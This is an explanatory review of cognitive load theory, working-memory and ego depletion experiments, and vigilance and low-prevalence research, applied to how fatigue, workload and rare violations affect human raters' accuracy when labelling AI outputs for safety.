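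De Jong listed fourteen studies in which groups performed differently but reported similar load, and two with the reverse pattern. The researchers often attributed such results to outside factors such as motivation, without questioning the scale. De Jong also pointed out that the theory is about overload, while ratings only show that one group reported more load than another. Nobody knows which point on the scale corresponds to a full working memory. In one study the best-performing group rated its load at about 3 out of 7 on average, and in another the worst-performing group gave 2.5.

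The 2019 version of the theory is less exposed to this criticism because it no longer counts germane load in the total. Researchers can't explain away a failed prediction by saying that the extra load was the good kind. They can still explain it away on other grounds, such as that the material was too simple or the learners too experienced for the effect to appear.

Sweller gave a more favourable account of these exceptions in 2023. He argued that failed replications had repeatedly exposed details missing from the theory, and that adding them had improved it. His first example is the advantage of studying worked examples over solving problems. He and his colleagues found it with algebra but failed for several years to find it with geometry or the physics of motion. They eventually blamed split attention, because learners had to divide their attention between text and diagrams, whereas algebra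 solutions run from one line to the next. Once they integrated the text with the diagrams, the advantage appeared there too.

This remedy failed too. Students learned more from a diagram of blood flow when the researchers removed its text, because the arrows already showed where the blood went. Sweller calls this the redundancy effect. A third failure led to the transient-information effect. When spoken explanations unexpectedly did worse than written ones, Wayne Leahy and Sweller suspected that the speech had been too long. They reproduced the result with long explanations, then shortened them and found that speech did better than writing.

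Leahy and Sweller's second experiment is the best support for Sweller's account, because they proposed a reason for the exception and then tested it on new material, where it could have failed. The argument is much weaker when a researcher names the exception only after seeing the results. Each new effect makes the theory more precise if researchers state in advance which effect applies, but gives them more ways to fit the results if they choose afterwards. Sweller also accepts that researchers can only estimate element interactivity, because measuring it exactly would require knowing what is in each person's long-term memory. Even in a careful study, researchers therefore have some freedom in how they estimate it.

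### A new screen lowers accuracy

Suppose that a team moves its labelling policy from another tab to a panel beside the conversation, and accuracy falls from 90 to 84 per cent. Nobody measured load beforehand. A supporter of the theory could say that practised raters already knew the policy, so the panel was redundant and added extraneous load. But the theory would have offered an equally good explanation for any other result:

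| Accuracy with the panel | Explanation available afterwards | How to test it on new items |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | The panel is redundant for practised raters | Hide it from half of them; their accuracy should recover |
| Stays the same | The items are too simple to fill working memory | Use complex items; the panel should now help novices |
| Rises | Raters no longer have to remember text while they look for a rule | Move the policy back; accuracy should fall most on complex items |

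De Jong's criticism is therefore right about the original result, which does not support the theory. Sweller's approach is useful for the next step, which is to hide the panel from practised raters. If their accuracy does not recover, redundancy was the wrong explanation. The team should also consider causes unrelated to load, such as smaller text, buttons in unfamiliar places, or raters who now skim because the policy looks easy to consult. Asking raters afterwards how hard they found the old screen would not replace the missing measurement, since they may already know that accuracy has fallen.

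To make a real prediction, the team would have to write down, before anyone sees the screen, which items are complex and which are simple, the element count for each, which raters are novices, and what the new layout adds or removes. At the same stage, it should set the time limit and say whether raters may take notes, since both affect the peak load. It should also name the measure of performance, the smallest change that counts, and the result that would go against the theory.

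One such prediction might be that the panel will raise novices' d-prime on complex items by at least 0.3, change it by less than 0.1 on simple items, and give practised raters no benefit. Reaction times on a secondary task should improve only where d-prime does. An equal gain on simple and complex items would count against the theory. The team would need many raters to detect changes this small. It would also need a trial run to find items hard enough to cause errors, because nobody knows a rater's capacity in advance. It should also check that the secondary task detects the difference between simple and complex items on the old screen. Otherwise, if the new screen made no difference to reaction times, a supporter could say the measure was not sensitive enough.

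### Why a lower workload rating does not show better judgements

A rater can reduce their workload by doing the job badly. For example, a rater who stops checking the policy and approves anything that looks harmless will truthfully report less effort, but will miss more violations.

Even when people work honestly, the strain they report can be a poor guide to their accuracy. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people reported more stress with the timer running, but their accuracy barely changed. They answered 68 per cent of easy questions correctly with the timer and 69 per cent without it. For hard questions, the figures were 51 and 52 per cent. Leppink and colleagues found a similar pattern with the probability problem. The order of the explanations changed the ratings of extraneous load but made no significant difference to scores on the later test, and no load rating from before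 the test predicted those scores.

In a follow-up with language and statistics students, *Effects of pairs of problems and examples on task performance*, Leppink, Paas and colleagues did find that students who reported more intrinsic and extraneous load tended to have lower statistics exam scores. That could simply be because weaker students found everything harder. A 2024 meta-analysis, *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes*, found that perceived effort was related to results only indirectly, apparently through confidence. Learners who felt they were making more effort were less confident that they had learned the material, and lower confidence went with lower results. By analogy, a drop in raters' workload scores may mainly show that they feel surer of their labels.

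Combining effort and performance in one score can make matters worse. In 1993 Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed a measure of efficiency, which researchers usually write as

E = (P − R) / √2,

where P is performance and R is the effort rating, both in standard deviations from the average. A careful rater who is one standard deviation above average on both scores 0. A careless rater who is half a standard deviation below average in accuracy, but one and a half below in effort, scores 0.71 and appears more efficient. Evaluators should therefore report accuracy separately. If two screens give equally accurate labels, a lower workload rating is still a good reason to choose the one that raters find easier.

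## Learning experiments on whether effort uses up working memory

Cognitive load theory can explain rater fatigue only if effort uses up working memory. *Extending Cognitive Load Theory to Incorporate Working Memory Resource Depletion* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) added this idea to the theory and tested it in two classroom experiments.

### How depletion entered the theory

The idea came from research on self-control. In 2007 the psychologist Brandon Schmeichel found that students who had to write a story without using the letters a or n then did worse on a working memory test than students who could use any letters. In 2003 he and two co-authors had found that similar efforts impaired reasoning and reading comprehension, but not the memorising of nonsense syllables. Chen and colleagues linked this difference to element interactivity, which is higher in reasoning than in memorising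 syllables.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on the spacing effect, which psychologists have known about since the 1880s. People learn more from study sessions with gaps between them than from the same amount of study without gaps (massed study). The usual explanations concern memory for the material. For example, people forget some of it during a gap, and the effort of recalling it strengthens the memory. Chen and colleagues suggested instead that continuous study uses up working memory, so pupils learn less as a massed lesson goes on. If so, those pupils should also do worse on a working memory test immediately afterwards.

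### Two experiments in a primary school

In the first experiment, 85 pupils aged about 10, from two existing classes in Chengdu, China, studied how to add fractions with different denominators. Each class spent a total of 15 minutes on three worked examples, each followed by a similar problem to solve. One class did this in a single lesson, while the other did five minutes a day for three days.

In the working memory test, pupils saw an equation for five seconds, marked it as right or wrong, and tried to remember its first digit. After three to six equations they wrote down the digits in order. The massed class took this test straight after the lesson, and the spaced class took it on the fourth day. Both classes then took a test on fractions. The researchers excluded 31 pupils who had written down each digit as it appeared, which left 54.

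The second experiment involved 82 pupils aged about 11, again in two classes. This time each class had massed lessons in one week and spaced lessons in the other. The pupils studied negative numbers in the first week and equations containing fractions in the second. In the memory test, they could not write anything until a whole set of equations had disappeared, so they had to remember their right-or-wrong judgements as well as the digits. They also rated the test's difficulty from 1 to 9. The researchers analysed data from only 61 pupils, mainly because some of the others had left to train for a mathematics competition.

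| Lessons | Digits recalled | Equations judged correctly | Mathematics test | Difficulty of memory test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, massed | 47% | 80% | 46% | not asked |
| Experiment 1, spaced | 78% | 91% | 75% | not asked |
| Experiment 2, week 1, massed | 62% | 66% | 63% | 7.5 |
| Experiment 2, week 1, spaced | 51% | 80% | 84% | 7.0 |
| Experiment 2, week 2, massed | 77% | 77% | 21% | 5.9 |
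| Experiment 2, week 2, spaced | 86% | 84% | 30% | 2.9 |

In the first experiment, the spaced class did significantly better on all three measures. In the second, pupils judged more equations correctly after spaced lessons and found the memory test easier, though most of the difference in difficulty came from the second week. But spacing showed no effect on their memory for digits. Averaged over both weeks, they recalled 70 per cent of the digits after massed lessons and 67 per cent after spaced ones. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because psychologists normally measure working memory capacity by the number of items recalled in such a test.

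### Other explanations for the pupils' scores

The spaced groups took the memory test a day after their last lesson, while the massed groups took it just after 15 minutes of mathematics. Chen and colleagues chose this design to test whether working memory capacity falls after effort and recovers after rest. They also point out that the spaced groups scored higher in mathematics even though they had an extra day to forget it. But the massed groups differed from the spaced ones in several ways, including a longer sitting, a different day and no night's sleep since the lesson, so the experiments can't show whether a ten-minute break would restore a rater's working memory.

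Nobody tested the pupils' working memory before the lessons either, so the two classes in the first experiment may have differed from the start. Excluding the pupils who wrote down digits could have increased any difference, since it removed 18 of 42 from the spaced class but only 13 of 43 from the massed class. If weaker pupils were more likely to write down the digits, the spaced class lost more of them.

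The scores were also unusually spread out. The massed class's digit scores had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, compared with about 29 for scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Many of these pupils must therefore have remembered either very little or nearly everything. A loss of working memory capacity might cause this if it affected some children far more than others, but it would also happen if some children gave up on a second 15 minutes of sums.

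Healey, Hasher and Danilova (2011), in *The Stability of Working Memory*, had already found another reason for caution. In their first experiment, students watched a six-minute silent video of a woman being interviewed while words flashed up in a corner of the screen. The half who were told to ignore the words later recalled 54 per cent of the words in a memory test, compared with 70 per cent for the other half. However, ignoring words did not reduce memory for arrows, and ignoring arrows reduced memory for arrows but not for words. If the effort had depleted a general resource, memory for both should have suffered.

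Healey and colleagues concluded that the first task had interfered with memory for similar material but had not used up any capacity. In two further experiments, they gave people a demanding attention task that had little in common with the memory test. People had to look away from a flashing cue to catch a letter on the other side of the screen. The task had no significant effect on their later memory for words or for positions in a grid. Each group had about 25 people, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect, and in the word experiment, people who had done the harder task did score 6 percentage points lower.

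Chen and colleagues knew of this work and responded by using numbers in both the lessons and the memory test, so that any depletion would be most likely to show. This also made interference more likely. The massed pupils had to remember digits just after 15 minutes of working with fractions, and the earlier numbers may have interfered with their recall.

Interference could affect raters too. A rater who has read ten conversations about self-harm may attribute a detail from one to the next. In that case, switching to another kind of item might help more than taking a break and returning to similar items.

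### Complex material and knowledgeable learners

The same research group has since tested whether depletion depends on complexity. In *Spacing and Interleaving Effects Require Distinct Theoretical Bases*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2021) acknowledged that nobody knew whether complex material depleted working memory more than simple material. They reviewed 48 studies that had found a spacing effect, 30 of which used simple material such as word pairs. If depletion causes the spacing effect in general, simple work must cause depletion too, which would contradict the prediction that depletion should hardly affect work on simple, repetitive items.

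In *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory* (2024), Chen and seven co-authors report four experiments with 341 participants that address this problem:

- In experiment 1, more complex material had a greater effect on working memory.
- In experiment 2, which used simple material, people learned more with gaps but showed no sign of depletion. The researchers suggest that people went over the material in their heads during the gaps.
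- In experiment 3, less knowledgeable learners studied more complex material. They learned more with gaps, and their working memory suffered without them.
- In experiment 4, more knowledgeable learners studied the same material as in experiment 3, and both effects disappeared.

This is the best evidence for the kind of depletion that matters to raters, because it follows the pattern that cognitive load theory predicts. By analogy, depletion should be a risk for a new rater who works through complicated conversations without a break, but not for a practised rater or one sorting obvious spam.

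The next study did not fit this pattern well. Chan, Chen and Paas (2025), in *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion*, ran one experiment with simple material and one with complex material. Gaps improved learning in both experiments, but working memory did not decline in either. Chan and colleagues suggest that depletion may not occur with complex material if learners already have schemas for it. The 2024 results make this plausible, but the theory then fits either outcome unless researchers predict in advance which learners will show depletion.

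The definition of rest is also unclear. Chen, Paas and Sweller counted any period without deliberate learning as rest, even if people spent it subtracting sevens from 100. By that definition, a rater who judges outputs all day without trying to learn anything is resting. Depletion can explain rater fatigue only if effort in general uses up working memory, but the spacing experiments have mostly tested the effort of learning.

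### Recalling words, then doing arithmetic

Another way to test depletion is to vary the effort of the first task while keeping its length the same. Recalling a list takes more effort than rereading it, so it should leave less working memory for the next task. Leahy and Sweller tested this in children aged 9 and 10. In one of two experiments, they found lower working memory scores after recall, but only when the test came immediately and not a week later. They took this as a sign of depletion and recovery. Pastötter, Urban and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Practice Enhances New Learning*, reject this interpretation because the effect of recall did not differ significantly between the immediate and delayed tests.

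Pastötter and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 64 students. The students learned lists of 12 words, and either recalled or reread the first two lists before doing arithmetic. In one experiment the arithmetic was unfamiliar. Students had to subtract one number from another and decide whether a third number divided the result exactly. They solved an average of 4.0 problems out of 6 after recalling the words and 4.2 after rereading them, which was not a significant difference. The other experiment used simple multiplication, and recall made no significant difference there either. The combined data were about ten times more likely if recall had no effect on arithmetic than if it had one.

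This is good evidence about adults, but only for a small amount of effort. Students spent 45 seconds recalling each list, and unrelated words have low element interactivity, so the task may have been too brief and simple to deplete anyone. Pastötter and colleagues accept that more complex material needs testing. They also found that scores on the unfamiliar arithmetic fell slightly from the first set of problems to the second, while scores on multiplication rose. Depletion could explain why only the more complex work got worse, but the evidence for the fall was weak, and the fall was no larger after recall.

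The evidence is stronger that some mental resource runs down over much shorter periods. Greeno, Morey and Popov (2025), in *Encoding serial items depletes cognitive resource*, asked people to remember the last few items of a list without knowing how long it would be. Between items, people made quick judgements, such as whether a tone was high or low. After the first few items, the amount to remember stopped growing because each new item replaced an old one, but people's judgements kept getting slower, except when they had to remember only two items.

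The three researchers had disagreed beforehand about what causes this slowing, but they concluded that the results mostly fit a model in which each new item drains a resource. In this model, the resource starts to recover within seconds of the end of the list. The model could help explain why a rater loses track in the middle of a long conversation. It could explain a decline over an afternoon only if some of the loss remained after each rated item and accumulated, which these experiments did not test.

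### The large replications of ego depletion

Psychologists have tested a broader version of the idea, called ego depletion, on a much larger scale. The theory is that using self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Self-control is not the same as working memory, but work on working memory depletion in cognitive load theory grew out of this research and uses the same basic design, in which people do a demanding task and then a second task that measures what they have left.

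A meta-analysis of early published studies found a difference between the groups of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). But Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) acknowledge in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* that another meta-analysis found that small studies had inflated the effect, and put it close to zero after correcting for this.

Groups of laboratories then ran the same experiments, following plans they had registered in advance. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories, and *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) combined results from 36. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) involved 12.

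| Project | Laboratories | People | Effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| Vohs and colleagues | 36 | 2,461 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | above zero |

The largest of these effects, 0.10, would move an average performer from the 50th percentile to the 46th. Excluding the people who may have answered at random raises it to 0.16, which would move that performer only to the 44th. The digit scores in Chen and colleagues' first experiment differed by about 0.9, enough to move an average pupil to the 18th percentile. A fractions lesson may be far more draining for a ten-year-old than these tasks are for a student, but it seems more likely that much of the difference between the two classes had another cause.

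Supporters of ego depletion objected that the tasks had not depleted anyone. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, noted that people in that study had to cross out the letter e according to complicated rules without first forming a habit of crossing out every e, so they had less to resist. Vohs and colleagues restored the habit-forming step in 20 of their laboratories. People crossed out every e for seven minutes, then worked for eight minutes under new rules or the same one. The combined effect on how long and how often they attempted a set of puzzles was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

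The other 16 laboratories had people write a story without the letters a or n, as Schmeichel had in 2007. People found this much harder than ordinary writing, but afterwards they estimated quantities, such as the number of seeds in a watermelon, just as well (d = 0.01). Estimating is not a test of working memory, so this does not directly contradict Schmeichel's result, but it weakens the claim that five minutes of awkward writing drains a resource needed for thinking in general. In *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016) likewise found no depletion after a video task, which is also among the most widely used ways to induce it.

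Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the study by Vohs and colleagues doesn't settle whether ego depletion exists. Even if the effect is real, the large studies suggest that 5 to 15 minutes of effort makes very little difference to how well adults perform afterwards.

### Running out of capacity or holding back effort

People might also do worse after long effort because they become less willing to try. Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that exerting self-control reduces the motivation to keep exerting it. Healey and colleagues describe a related proposal from 2010 that people with low motivation become worse at detecting and correcting their own mistakes. A rater who had lost motivation could still follow a complicated conversation but would skim it, and would not go back to check a doubtful label.

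A bonus can help distinguish depletion from lost motivation. Suppose a rater's hit rate falls from 90 to 75 per cent over three hours, and the team then offers a large bonus for every violation the rater catches in the next batch. If the hit rate returns to 90 per cent without any rest, the rater still had the capacity. If it stays at 75 per cent despite an obvious effort, some resource has been depleted. A partial recovery would be harder to interpret, because a depleted rater might also make up some of the loss by trying harder.

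Vohs and colleagues tested one part of the motivational account. People who had done the demanding task reported slightly more fatigue than the others (3.3 compared with 2.9 on a seven-point scale) and no less motivation on the second task (5.3 compared with 5.1). This counts against the idea that a few minutes of effort makes people less willing to try. But their performance barely fell either, so there was little for lower motivation to explain, and the researchers asked about motivation only after the second task. Students in one short experiment may also stay willing to try for longer than raters with hundreds of items left.

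Beliefs about willpower are a less promising explanation. In a 2010 experiment with 60 people, Job, Dweck and Walton found that only those who believe willpower is limited showed ego depletion. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, call the statistical evidence for this shaky, and Vohs and colleagues found no such difference in their much larger sample. So there is little reason to expect that telling raters their willpower is unlimited would keep their labels accurate.

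### From a 15-minute lesson to a working day

These results cannot be extrapolated to a day of labelling. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the massed class recalled 31 percentage points fewer digits than the spaced class after 15 minutes of lessons. If effort had caused the whole difference and the loss continued at the same rate, the pupils would have recalled no digits after another 23 minutes. Children work through whole mornings at school without losing their working memory, so either the loss soon levels off or depletion did not cause most of the difference.

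The null results do not extend to long rating sessions either. Adults may be almost unaffected by fifteen minutes of crossing out letters, but they are affected by three hours of judging conversations about suicide. None of the adults in these experiments worked for nearly that long, and working memory that recovers quickly after a short task might recover more slowly after a long one. For now, it is reasonable to treat depletion as a possible cause of errors by new raters on complex items, and as an unlikely one for practised raters on simple items. The experiments provide no basis for setting a maximum session length.

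A team with its own raters could test depletion more directly. It would test the raters' working memory before and after a three-hour session by asking them to remember positions in a grid, so that the text they had been reading could not interfere. A second group would take both tests but spend the three hours away from work, to show how much people improve from taking the test twice. Before the second test, the team would offer half of each group a bonus for a good score. If effort depletes working memory, the raters should do worse than the rested group even when both are offered the bonus. If the bonus removes the difference, the raters had been holding back effort, and better pay or more varied work might improve their labels more than a longer break would.

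## Experiments on sustained attention and rare targets

The adults in the depletion experiments worked for about 15 minutes. Since the 1940s, psychologists who study sustained attention have kept people at duller tasks for up to two hours. They have found that people miss more targets the longer they do simple, monotonous work, although cognitive load theory predicts hardly any loss on such work.

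### Mackworth's clock

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) trace this research to the radar operators of the Second World War, who spotted fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task. For two hours, Royal Air Force observers watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular jumps, about one a second, and had to press a button when it occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed more of the double jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting infrequent signals the vigilance decrement. Mackworth recommended watches of no more than 30 minutes.

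The clock puts almost no load on working memory, since the observer has to remember only how far the pointer normally jumps. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could each reduce or remove the decline in Mackworth's observers, but urging them to pay attention made no difference. The effect of the telephone call is hard to explain with any theory of depletion, because a call leaves little time for a used-up capacity to return. The failure of urging suggests that the observers were not simply choosing to be lazy, although a request is a much weaker incentive than a bonus.

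### Overload, underload and a stricter threshold

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that, after more than 75 years, the cause of the decrement is still an open question. Resource theories explain it as a kind of overload. Watching for a signal that could come at any moment takes continuous effort, even if each judgement is easy, and the effort uses up attention faster than it recovers. This resembles the depletion that Chen and colleagues proposed for learners, but it does not require the person to hold many pieces of information in mind.

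Other psychologists blame underload. They argue that the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so people respond automatically or start thinking about something else. A rater whose mind has wandered might click "safe" on ten short messages without taking them in. That rater would miss violations but raise no false alarms, so the labels would look much like those of someone with a stricter threshold for flagging.

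People may also become less willing to report a signal without any loss of attention. At the start of a session they tend to expect more signals than there are, so they report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer and miss some of the real ones. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. The same could easily happen to raters, because a training batch usually contains far more violations than real traffic does.

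Researchers have tried to choose among these explanations by testing whether sensitivity (d-prime) falls during a watch or only the threshold moves. Two teams published opposite answers in 1963. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. Listening for a slightly louder tone in a series of tones requires this comparison, whereas a tone within a burst of noise can be detected from the burst alone. The proposal would fit cognitive load theory, because it predicts that sensitivity falls only on tasks that use memory.

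A 1995 meta-analysis gave that idea only weak support. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the results by type of task. When events came quickly and consisted of symbols such as digits, the effect size was 0.76 for tasks that required people to remember a standard and 0.47 for tasks that did not. For simple sights and sounds, the effect sizes were 0.72 and 0.74 respectively. Memory therefore seems to have mattered only for symbols, which are closer to text labelling than sights and sounds are, but the 0.76 figure comes from only five conditions.

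Some of these falls in sensitivity may not be real. Suppose that a rater's true d-prime stays at 3.0 while the threshold rises from 2.5 to 3.0. The hit rate falls from 69 to 50 per cent. The false-alarm rate falls from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent, but among 100 acceptable items the likeliest number of false alarms is zero both times. Since z(0) is minus infinity, researchers often replace zero with half an item, here 0.5 per cent. This gives

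Early: 0.50 − (−2.58) = 3.08

Late: 0.00 − (−2.58) = 2.58

The calculated d-prime falls by half a standard deviation, although the rater can tell good from bad as well as before.

Thomson and others demonstrated the problem by asking people to respond to names of four-legged animals among names of everyday objects. For one group, they added lures, which were names of animals without four legs. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words together, but not when they compared only the four-legged animals with the lures, which were similar enough to cause false alarms. A labelling team can take the same precaution by adding acceptable items that closely resemble violations.

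Klein and Feltmate accept that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but they don't think every such loss should be dismissed. They recommend repeating the comparison of task types with better methods. Lapses also make these losses harder to interpret. In one large data set that had seemed to show falling sensitivity, researchers found evidence for lapses instead once they modelled the two separately.

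Feedback can also reduce the decline in sensitivity without giving people any rest. In an 18-minute task in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026), sensitivity fell with an effect size of 1.09 when people received no feedback and 0.40 when they did. At least part of the decline therefore probably occurred because people failed to apply attention they still had.

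### When violations are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, however long they have been working, which is known as the prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of baggage, with no time limit. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

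*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Making targets rare raised people's thresholds for reporting one by 1.8 standard deviations on average and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The shift was about as large for radiologists and airport screeners as for novices. The average is probably too high, because small studies tended to report larger shifts, and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the results that qualified. But the direction is consistent enough that they expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

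The best evidence from professionals at work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1 per cent of the cases being read had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 added cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so on these figures rarity did more harm than a long session.

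A stricter threshold explains only part of that gap. The false-alarm rate was 20 per cent in the hospital and 27 per cent in the laboratory. If d-prime had stayed at its laboratory value of 1.79, a threshold strict enough to produce that reduction would have raised misses from 12 to about 17 per cent. The rest of the gap could come from radiologists ending their search sooner when they expected to find nothing, from other differences between a hospital and a laboratory, or from chance, since the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

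The effect isn't universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare abnormalities, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, showed that many misses disappear when people can correct a hasty response. In a long run of acceptable items, raters get used to pressing "safe" and may press it before they have finished deciding. An undo button would be an easy safeguard to add to a labelling tool.

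Some categories of violation can also be much rarer than violations overall. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of searches, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in less than 0.15 per cent. A safety policy with dozens of categories creates the same conditions. Raters may be good at catching insults, which they see every day, but poor at catching requests for help with a nerve agent, which they see once a month.

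For AI evaluation, the main danger is that the hit rate depends on the model under test. Suppose 10 per cent of an old model's responses are harmful and 1 per cent of a new model's are. If raters miss 10 per cent of the old model's harmful responses and 30 per cent of the new one's, they catch 900 in 10,000 responses from the old model and 70 in 10,000 from the new one. Ignoring false alarms, the new model appears almost thirteen times safer, when it is ten times safer.

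Checking raters on a test set can overstate how many violations they catch in real work. If half the test items are violations, raters might catch 88 per cent of them, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. An evaluator who used that figure to correct the count of 70 would estimate 80 violations when there were 100. Planted violations should therefore be about as rare as real ones, although collecting enough of them is then slow.

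It is harder to predict which way raters will err because the direction depends partly on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a much stronger shift towards "absent" when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Raters seldom receive such feedback. In experiments where people sort items without feedback along a continuous scale, such as from harmless to harmful, they often shift the other way, widening a category to include milder examples as clear ones become scarce. A rater who hardly ever sees a real threat might then start flagging rude remarks. In studies closer to real screening work, lack of feedback has mostly removed the shift towards "absent" without producing a clear shift the other way.

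### A trial with more than a million women

Breast screening resembles safety rating more closely than the clock test does, because trained people make a long series of judgements, very few cases are positive, and the material stays on the screen until they decide. In England, two readers separately examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through batches of about 35 women, normally in the same order, so if attention fades during a batch, both readers are least attentive when they examine the same women at the end.

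Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested having the two readers go through each batch of cases in opposite orders, so that one would be fresh for the cases the other read last. For a year at each of 46 screening centres, software randomly assigned each batch to either the same order for both readers or opposite orders. The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers.

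Changing the order made no difference to cancer detection. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87 per cent when they read them in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman as in the first, so there was no decline for the change to correct. Their recall rate did fall, from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent over 40 cases. Since they found as many cancers, nearly all of the extra early recalls must have been false alarms.

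A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so any decline might have started later. The trial also could not count cancers that both readers missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues addressed both problems in a 2024 analysis of the same data. They joined batches that a reader had examined without a break of at least 20 minutes, which gave runs of up to 200 women, lasting more than two hours for most readers. They also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of screening. The share of cancers that readers found did not change significantly over a run. The recall rate fell from 4.7 per cent at the start to 3.2 per cent at the 200th woman, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

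This does not rule out a small decline in detection. In the 2024 model, each additional five women multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998. Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall of about 8 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 21 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women reported a significant decline of 5 per cent over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for the same number of cases is about 4 per cent, so the two results are closer than the studies' conclusions suggest. In both studies, false alarms fell much more than detection did. The Norwegian figures could also reflect radiologists putting difficult cases aside for later.

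Breaks also affected the recall rate, but they did not improve detection. Readers initially recalled about 5 per cent of women after at least eight hours away from the work, and 4.7 per cent after a break of 20 minutes or more. In both cases the rate then fell again. If raters behave in the same way, an item's chance of being flagged will depend partly on how soon after a break it appears, so a team comparing two models should mix their outputs at random within each session.

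Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why the readers sustained their performance so much better than Mackworth's observers. A tumour stays in view, unlike a double jump, which vanishes after a second. Readers also choose their own pace and breaks, and they care about finding cancer. The psychologist Donald Broadbent had already concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. Pace may matter just as much. In a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, there was limited evidence of a decline at low and medium workloads, but a decline appeared when bags came quickly.

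Most text raters are like the readers, because a conversation stays on the screen. A strict timer could make them more like the baggage screeners. The evidence gives little reason to copy the 30-minute limits common in other watching jobs. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where the 30-minute limit came from even for American airport screeners.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

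If effort depletes working memory, judgements should worsen most on complex items, but if monotony is the cause, they should worsen most on simple ones, especially when targets are rare. The mammogram results can't be used to test which prediction is right, because reading mammograms is neither clearly complex nor clearly simple. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled but often intellectually unchallenging.

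A labelling experiment could vary complexity and rarity separately. Researchers would randomly assign raters to four groups, which would each work for two hours without feedback. Two groups would check whether a short message reveals someone's home address. The other two would apply the five-rule policy on medicines and distress to whole conversations. Within each pair, one group would see violations in 5 per cent of items and the other in 50 per cent. All the raters would train on a similar mix of violations and acceptable items, and nobody would tell them how common violations will be.

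Both kinds of item should be about equally hard at the start, with a d-prime near 2, so that there is room for a fall and enough false alarms to measure. The short messages can be made hard with near misses, such as the address of a shop run from someone's house. They would still involve few interacting elements. The explanations then predict different changes between the first half-hour and the last:

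| Items and violations | Depleted working memory | Underload | Learning that violations are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, rare | Little change | Largest fall in d-prime, with many lapses | Threshold rises, d-prime steady |
| Simple, common | Little change | Smaller fall in d-prime | Little change |
| Complex, rare | d-prime falls | Little change | Threshold rises, d-prime steady |
| Complex, common | d-prime falls | Little change | Little change |

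More than one explanation may be right. For example, d-prime could fall on complex items while the threshold rises where violations are rare. Researchers would therefore need to report both d-prime and the threshold for every group.

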